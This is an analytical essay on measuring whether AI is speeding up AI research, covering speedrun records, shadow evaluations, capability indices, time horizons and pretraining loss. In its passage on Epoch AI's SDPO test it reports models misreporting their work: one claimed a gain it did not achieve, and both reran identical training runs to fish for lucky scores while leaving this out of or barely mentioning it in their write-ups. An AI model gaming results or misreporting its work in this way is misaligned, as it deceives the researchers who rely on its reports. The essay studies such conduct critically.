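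To tell faster research from more output, a forecaster needs to know how many attempts a record took and how much computing power they used. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports both. In May the company let two coding agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work for two weeks on a nanoGPT track that counts training steps instead of time. The agents could change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial values and some settings. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The human record was 2,990 steps, and the better agent reached 2,930, an improvement of 2%.

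We can't tell from these figures whether the agents were better or worse researchers than the people they beat, because we don't know how many runs the people made. But the figures provide a baseline for later agents. If a newer agent started from the same 2,990 steps and reached 2,930 in 1,000 runs, it would be ten times as efficient per run. The comparison would be fair only if the newer agent's training data did not include the winning method.

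The AI researcher Jerry Tworek finds the low yield reassuring. Tworek wrote that, considering how many tokens people had used on nanoGPT speedruns for so little gain, "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead." This is a reasonable inference about the agents of the time. It would be stronger if other entrants reported their failures as carefully as Prime Intellect reported its runs, because a list of records includes only the ideas that worked.

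### Other ways a series can mislead

Some records come from exploiting the scoring. The disputed CIFAR-10 time may be one, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* says nanoGPT suffers from benchmark hacking as well. Agents that make thousands of attempts are more likely to stumble on a loophole, even if nobody asks them to look for one.

Luck can have the same effect as a loophole. Training runs with identical settings rarely give identical results. If the time to reach the target has a standard deviation of 0.5%, the best of 1,000 runs will be about 1.6% faster than the average, with no improvement in the method. Organisers can remove this advantage by averaging several fresh runs of each entry. Repeated tuning against the same test data is harder to address and requires a second test set that entrants never see.

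A series of records can also speed up or slow down because people gain or lose interest. The prize contest for RSA numbers ended more than a decade ago, so the six-year gap before September 2026 may be partly due to few people trying. The gap makes the two new records look like a sharper break than they were. The record has since stayed at 896 bits, at least up to 1 December, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks it. We can't infer a slowdown in AI's abilities from that pause without knowing whether anyone had attempted a larger number.

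Most series have too few records to reveal a doubling in their rate. The Poisson calculation for Green's list also applies here. A series that averages one record a year should produce about 10 in ten years, with just under a 5% chance of 16 or more. At double the rate, it should produce about 20, with an 84% chance of at least 16. A good chance of detecting the change therefore takes about a decade of records. The matrix exponent, with roughly one record every two years between 2010 and 2025, would have needed about 20 years. nanoGPT averaged 3.5 records a month up to March 2026, so three months would be enough, provided that the number of attempts stayed constant.

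Finally, AI companies keep many of their improvements private. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process whose results made text generation over 15% more efficient. This gain would not have appeared in any of the public series, and outsiders know about it only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Secrecy can distort the timing as well. Suppose a company secretly halves its training time every year for three years and then publishes its methods. The public record would improve eightfold in a day, and a forecaster would place the breakpoint on the date of publication, although the company had been improving at a steady rate. When a company releases a large gain at once, the date it first achieved the result is more useful than the date of the announcement.

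## Grading AI research instead of counting it

Lists of records, papers and solved problems leave out failed attempts. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the research question and budget in advance and grading a single answer. An agent that writes ten papers then scores no better than one that writes a single good paper. Experts on the subject can grade the answer, or evaluators can compare it with a result the agent hasn't seen.

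Peer review also grades papers, but too inconsistently for this purpose. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit as many papers as they like and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

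### Open-ended questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the main research question from each of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when changes in tabular data have made a model's predictions less accurate.

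Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use, further credit for GPUs, and web access. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, add the sixth day and ask for clearer writing.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion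 "a huge leap".

Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent. Over fifteen rounds, their own reviewing agents never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Both agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. Before the experiment, 12 of the project's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate, both papers would still be rejected 49% of the time. The agents' logs are more informative, because many of the same mistakes recurred when Kirgis and colleagues gave the tabular question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software. Sol did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing the paper.

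The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team are known for arguing that imminent, runaway self-improvement is unlikely, and the team chose the questions, set up the agents and interpreted the logs. The team discloses this and has published the graders' reviews so others can check them. Bias could get a borderline paper rejected, but these papers don't seem to have been borderline, and both broke the conference's page limit.

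A more serious gap is that nobody gave other human researchers the same questions and six days to answer them. The original researchers had taken months, so a capable outsider might have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, because the agents didn't use the resources they had and the graders objected to poor choices rather than to a lack of experiments.

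Graders' opinions matter less when an agent's work is compared with a hidden result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned to predict text. They had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and cut off their internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

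On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over an existing baseline. But it slowed training. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying known methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a better score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left out its own reruns. The best of many identical runs overstates how good the method is, as with speedrun records. So even with a fixed target, an agent can gain from extra output unless somebody checks how it got its result.

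Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both thinking of ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. They add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The test has used only one hidden method so far, and models might do better or worse on others.

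### Well-specified goals

Models do far better when someone has already defined success. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

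The average speed-up therefore grew 17-fold in 11 months. Because the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the models became much better at optimising code. But the size of the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. On the nanoGPT speedrun, where people had already spent two years looking for improvements, Prime Intellect's agents beat the human record by only 2%. AI companies' own training code is also heavily tuned, so they can't expect it to run 52 times faster.

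Anthropic's agents also beat people on a safety research problem with a clear score. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Each method was scored by the share of the resulting performance loss it recovered. Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

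An agent can do well on such problems through fast trial and error, without being good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill separately, using eight new, private machine-learning tasks. On each task, a "Researcher" proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The Researcher was one of 20 AI models or one of 24 human experts, who could not use AI to help design or interpret experiments. Each attempt allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

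Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at the same task. If the best human attempt used 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the model used 20, the model was twice as efficient. They call this ratio a compute multiplier, but it applies to the compute used for experiments, not to the compute used to train a finished model.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. This is a strong result because the model's average over repeated attempts was compared with the best of at least two people on each task. The interval is wide because efficiency varied greatly from task to task.

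Whether progress has accelerated depends on how the same runs are measured. The models' experimental efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. Their final scores, without adjusting for how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in that rate.

Diminishing returns may explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 0.95 is half as efficient as the expert. A later model that reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and 1.05 after 40 is twice as efficient as the expert. Between the two models, the 40-hour score rises by 11% and efficiency quadruples. If models are approaching the level at which extra computing adds little, steady growth in their scores could produce accelerating growth in efficiency.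 Models do need less compute to reach a given score, but the 3-month doubling time isn't the rate at which their research results are improving.

The models' efficiency also seems to depend on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by about half, although with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. If Opus 5.5 also lost half its efficiency, it would be only about 1.15 times as efficient as experts who could see the score. Experts would probably also do worse without the score.

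### Judging results and choosing what to try

Researchers often have to choose their next step before they can measure whether it is right. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes such choices, using 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude and taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

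If we treat the two results as independent samples, the improvement of 13 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 25. The judge could also favour suggestions that resemble its own. The main limitation, as Anthropic acknowledges, is that it deliberately chose moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the test can't show whether models or researchers are better overall. For example, if researchers go wrong in 5% of their decisions, a model that does better in 64% of those cases but worse in 20% of the others would improve about 3 decisions in every 100 and make 19 worse. The test is more useful for comparing models, because they are all tested on the same moments.

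Models also have trouble telling a real result from noise. The strongest human researchers in TasteVal began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely reran an experiment to check whether a result was real. The agents in the shadow evaluations made the related mistake of abandoning good ideas after one small test.

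AI models are also weak at choosing between research projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already compared. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 is about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing.

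In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared the proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. The comparison measures how well models predict human research, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

### How much of AI research has a clear score

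AI looks much better on some tests than on others, even when the model is the same. Experts firmly rejected the papers that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in the main shadow evaluations. Yet the same model could be close to expert level at improving a known score, since it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.78. TasteVal gave it a number after each scored experiment, whereas in the shadow evaluations it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer and when to start again.

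"Open-ended" can also mean either that the method is unspecified or that there is no clear test of success. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by Claude. In one session, Claude had to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Nobody had told it how to find the cause, but anyone could check whether a fix stopped the crashes, whereas a new theory of how models behave has no such test.

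A forecast depends on how much of AI research is like fixing the crash. Anthropic argues that most of it is, because major ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, who were on the team behind the shadow evaluations, agree that agents can speed up tasks with clear measures of success, such as making models more efficient. They don't think this will lead to explosive progress, because slower parts of the work would limit overall progress.

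If AI did all the well-specified work instantly, then by Amdahl's law research would go ten times as fast where that work had taken up 90% of researchers' time, but only twice as fast where it had taken up half. Nobody knows the real share at AI companies, which Kirgis and colleagues list as a limitation of their study.

TasteVal gives Anthropic's argument some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. But it found none among the human submissions either, most of which combined existing methods. So on short projects with a clear goal, people also make progress without inventing anything. TasteVal can't show whether combining known methods is enough over several years, when those methods may run out.

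### What a larger test would have to show

A larger shadow evaluation would give warning if agents began to succeed on unpublished questions about as often as skilled people with the same time and budget. Each evaluation would need new questions, because later models may have seen the earlier answers, as happened with SDPO. Graders should receive human and AI papers without knowing which is which, and the organisers should report every attempt. Including good human papers would also show whether AI reviewers can recognise good work, which Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell because both of their agents' papers were bad.

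If two papers are tested and both fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. If 30 out of 30 failed, it would be below about 10%. A test of that size could also detect a large improvement. If one generation of models succeeded on 3 questions out of 30 and the next on 12, the success rate would have risen by 30 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 9 to 51.

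For Epoch AI's test, the equivalent warning would be agents that achieve most of the gain from several different hidden methods, with the same training time and without relying on lucky reruns. The methods should also work on larger models.

The success rate matters more than the number of projects because people still have to check the results. Suppose 5% of an agent's projects are good and a researcher needs two days to check each one. The researcher then spends 40 days on average to find a good project, even if the agent runs twice as many. If the success rate rises to 50%, the researcher needs four days on average, and handing over whole projects becomes much more attractive.

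AI research could be speeding up even if agents keep failing these tests. AI companies may be able to make a lot of progress on well-specified work alone, and their models would then improve faster.

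## Measuring how fast the models improve

Forecasters can also check whether the models themselves are improving faster. To do this, they need a scale that lets them compare improvement in 2023 with improvement in 2026. No single benchmark provides one, because GPT-3.5 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for today's models, and today's models get almost everything right on tests from 2022.

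### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, joins many benchmarks into one long scale. It uses item response theory, a method psychologists use to compare people who answered different exam questions. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the gap between them predicts the score. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the equation:

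score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its discrimination, or how sharply scores rise as models get better. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If α_b is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 73% when its capability is one unit above.

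If models A and B score 27% and 73% on an easy benchmark, B is two units above A. If B and C score 27% and 50% on a hard benchmark, C is one unit above B and therefore three units above A, even though A and C have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI does this for about 200 models and 50 benchmarks at once, by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known scores.

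The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. So it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or to calculate percentage growth in the index. Forecasters should instead compare how many points the best models gain per year in different periods.

### Fitting two slopes

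The usual way to look for a change of pace is to fit one straight line to the scores before a breakpoint and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. In the invented scores below, the breakpoint is year 2, which belongs to both lines.

| Case | Best score in years 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Early slope | Late slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper trend | 100, 108, 116, 132, 148 | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
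| Same, last model 4 points higher | 100, 108, 116, 132, 152 | 8 | 18 | 2.25 |
| Same, last model 4 points lower | 100, 108, 116, 132, 144 | 8 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Old trend plus a single jump of 8 | 100, 108, 116, 132, 140 | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |

An error of four points in one model's score changes the ratio by a quarter. Errors of that size are realistic, since the confidence interval for GPT-5.2's score on the real index ran from 149 to 157. The last row is more worrying. Its models gain 8 points a year throughout, except for one jump, yet the fit gives a 50% speed-up. METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before is also a slope ratio. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well.

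Picking the breakpoint after seeing the data weakens the evidence, just as picking a list of solved problems afterwards does. If someone tested ten dates at the usual 5% level and kept the most significant result, the chance of a false alarm would be 40% if the tests were independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%. A commenter on the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* made a more basic objection, that two lines always fit at least as well as one because the extra parameter can fit the latest data point.

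### The acceleration of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI dates this 90% acceleration to April 2024. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding in a way that answers the objection about extra parameters. It compared eight curves, including a straight line, a pair of lines for two kinds of model, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models only, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. A curve that only fits noise does badly on this test. Epoch AI also left out individual models to see whether the best-predicting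 curve changed, and filled in the days between releases so that more frequent releases couldn't create an apparent acceleration.

Three of the four metrics had accelerated: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. A forecaster therefore can't use this analysis to tell a single speed-up from one that compounds.

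The slope of the best-known index of model capabilities nearly doubled in 2024, when AI did little AI research and Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct answers) and more computing power for each answer. People developed these methods without much help from AI, so a second doubling would not by itself be evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

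The best-score line also mixes companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger separated the scores by developer and attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company sped up about twofold, at different times, and the lead passed from one to the other, so the frontier did not speed up fourfold. Someone who fits a line through whichever company is ahead can mistake a change of leader for faster progress.

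### Whether the kink is in the models or the scale

Lewis doubts that the 2024 acceleration is real, because a point on the index may not always represent the same amount of capability. The logistic curve determines how far apart scores of 27% and 50% are, and other S-shaped curves fit benchmark results just as well. Strictly, the data support only a ranking. If every point beyond 116 in the first row of the table above counted half, the scores would become 100, 108, 116, 124 and 132. Every model would keep its rank, but the acceleration would disappear.

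That rescaling works only because it changes abruptly at 116, the score the models had reached when the trend broke. A smooth rescaling stretches the scale equally just before and just after the break, so it can't remove a sharp kink, though it can easily remove or create a gradual bend. A sudden change of slope is therefore stronger evidence than a slow upward curve, unless the scale itself changes abruptly at that score.

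Lewis suspects that a change in the benchmarks contributes to the apparent acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Their discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise with a model's ability, is on average about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks. METR's shortest tasks also come from a separate collection, which probably discriminates less sharply than the longer tasks. If so, the same artefact could affect both measures, and they would not corroborate each other. The fourth metric, WeirdML, uses a single benchmark throughout and showed no acceleration.

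Lewis calls this story far from conclusive, and Epoch AI has another explanation for the WeirdML results. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML, without outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

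On either account, the acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. The three metrics that accelerated focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models directly on the tasks. Some AI research is like that, but models might have improved no faster than before at the parts that aren't, such as judging which of two projects is better.

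### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon in hours, which have a natural meaning that ECI points lack. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its tasks, most of them in software, and fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success at each length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks, the doubling time depended heavily on the trend's start date.

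| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. This is about twice as fast as the original seven-month trend. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024. The tasks changed between the two estimates, so they don't show a slowdown, but they also give no sign that horizons sped up again during 2026. A forecaster who compared only the seven-month and 3.6-month figures would wrongly date the acceleration to 2026, when most of it dates from 2024.

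The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from its old task set to its new one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

The horizon is hardest to measure for the best models, because they pass nearly every task. Suppose each doubling of a task's length halves a model's odds of success, and METR has 20 tasks of the same length. A model that passes 10 has even odds, and passing one more raises the odds to 11:9 and the estimated horizon by 22%. A model that passes 18 has odds of 9:1, and passing one more raises them to 19:1. That more than doubles the estimated horizon, so one lucky run can look like several months of progress.

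METR's January set had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which came out soon afterwards, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues have since used new, harder tasks, on which the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

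The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR overestimates every human time by 50%, every horizon is also 50% too long, and the trend line on a logarithmic chart shifts upwards but keeps the same slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

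Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. If models had kept improving at the same rate, horizon growth should have slowed after that, but it didn't. This is some evidence that the speed-up is more than an artefact.

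The horizon does not measure capability on a linear scale. Lewis points out that it rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If every minute counted equally, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

### Pretraining loss

AI companies have long tracked a measure that needs neither benchmarks nor human timings. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. The measure is the model's loss on unseen text, which the nanoGPT speedrun also uses. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, note the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The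 loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of this number over all tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*).

If a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three correct tokens, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures for its models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had about 0.76. The (geometric) average probability these models gave the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

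METR fitted two lines to the pretraining loss data, one on each side of a breakpoint in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

A steeper fall is surprising, because loss normally gets harder to reduce. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the standard finding that loss falls as a power law in training compute. For example, if a model's loss is 0.400 above the lowest achievable level and each tenfold increase in compute cuts that excess by 11%, the excess falls to 0.356, then 0.317, then 0.282. Each tenfold increase reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in effective compute should make the line flatter. For the line to get seven times as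 steep, effective compute must have begun to grow much faster.

Much of the factor of seven, however, comes from a slow baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4, almost three years after it. Loss had fallen by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart, and the pace of 2026 is only about twice that.

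This long pause suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using the larger computers it had acquired in the meantime. If loss went from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in September 2026, the average fall was 0.043 a year, and a stall followed by a catch-up would produce a sharp kink even if research never sped up. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis. Progress in 2027 could help distinguish the two explanations, because a company that is catching up will slow down once it has used its backlog, while one whose AI is speeding up research need not.

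The steep part of the trend covers only about nine months, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. The sample is code, so training on more code could lower this loss without improving the model much elsewhere. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that it didn't correct for this. If the new method splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss per token about 11% higher. Uncorrected, that would hide some early progress, making the old trend look too flat and inflating the slope ratio.

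Loss also leaves out everything after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the ECI rose by 26 points while loss barely changed, so a forecaster who watched only loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best models in that group overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The proportion may be different at the leading companies.

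Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Outsiders can compare each company's loss with its own past levels, but not directly with the other company's, because the test texts and tokens differ.

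### Compute efficiency at fixed performance

An index, a time horizon and a loss curve all improve when a company buys more chips. The compute multiplier isolates the contribution of research by comparing how much training compute methods from different years need to reach the same performance. It also avoids the dispute about units, since the forecaster only has to know that two models perform equally well, not how much capability each point represents.

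For instance, a laboratory's effective compute might grow sixfold in one year and twelvefold in the next. If its training compute grew threefold and then sixfold, its methods doubled in efficiency each year, and the whole speed-up came from training compute. If training compute grew threefold both times, efficiency doubled in the first year and quadrupled in the second. That is two doublings instead of one, so the methods improved twice as fast.

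Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured training efficiency directly for 2019 to 2025. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of training text from each year and trained small models on various combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since they couldn't use loss when the training texts differed. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a doubling every 13 months. That is slower than Epoch AI's estimate of eight months for an earlier period, though within that estimate's margin of error.

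Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, far fewer than a leading model needs, so, like the nanoGPT speedrun, they may not reveal effects that depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a model design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but is four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that scaled up between those sizes would see its efficiency gain grow from 1.1-fold to fourfold without discovering anything. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure progress every few months, as they probably do, because the scale changes little between measurements.

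Efficiency figures can also leave out compute used by other models. A company may use a large model to write or select the training text for a smaller one, which will then reach the target with very little compute of its own. A fixed target also can't capture abilities that the old methods would not have reached with any amount of compute, so someone has to keep raising it.

Companies have the data for a much better version of this measure. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, the improvement came from larger training runs. If they lie well below it, OpenAI's methods or data improved.

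## Finding the cause of a speed-up

Models can start to improve faster for at least six reasons, and only one of them is that AI is doing research. To tell these causes apart, a forecaster needs evidence that one of them would produce and the others wouldn't.

- More training compute: the company trains on more chips, but its methods are no better. On a chart of scores against training compute, its new models lie on the old curve.
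- A new training method: gains are largest on the tasks that suit the method, and models trained without it stay on the old trend. Each company speeds up when it adopts the method, however little its researchers use AI.
- Catching up with competitors: a company that was behind copies what others already know. It improves faster than the leader, then slows to the leader's pace once it draws level.
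- Tuning to benchmarks: scores rise faster on well-known tests than on new tests the developer has never seen.
- Human discoveries: people had the important ideas, and projects that make little use of AI speed up as much as projects that use it heavily.
- AI doing research: progress speeds up some months after better AI tools arrive, most of all in the work where AI does the most. It would slow down again if researchers lost the tools.

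A company could test directly whether AI is causing a speed-up by taking AI away from randomly chosen research teams for several months. But a company racing its rivals has little reason to do that, so forecasters have to rely on the timing of the speed-up and on ruling out other causes.

Several causes can also act at once. For example, gw's suggested explanation for OpenAI's pretraining loss combines a backlog of human research with larger training runs, both of which would have steepened the loss curve in the same months.

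### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

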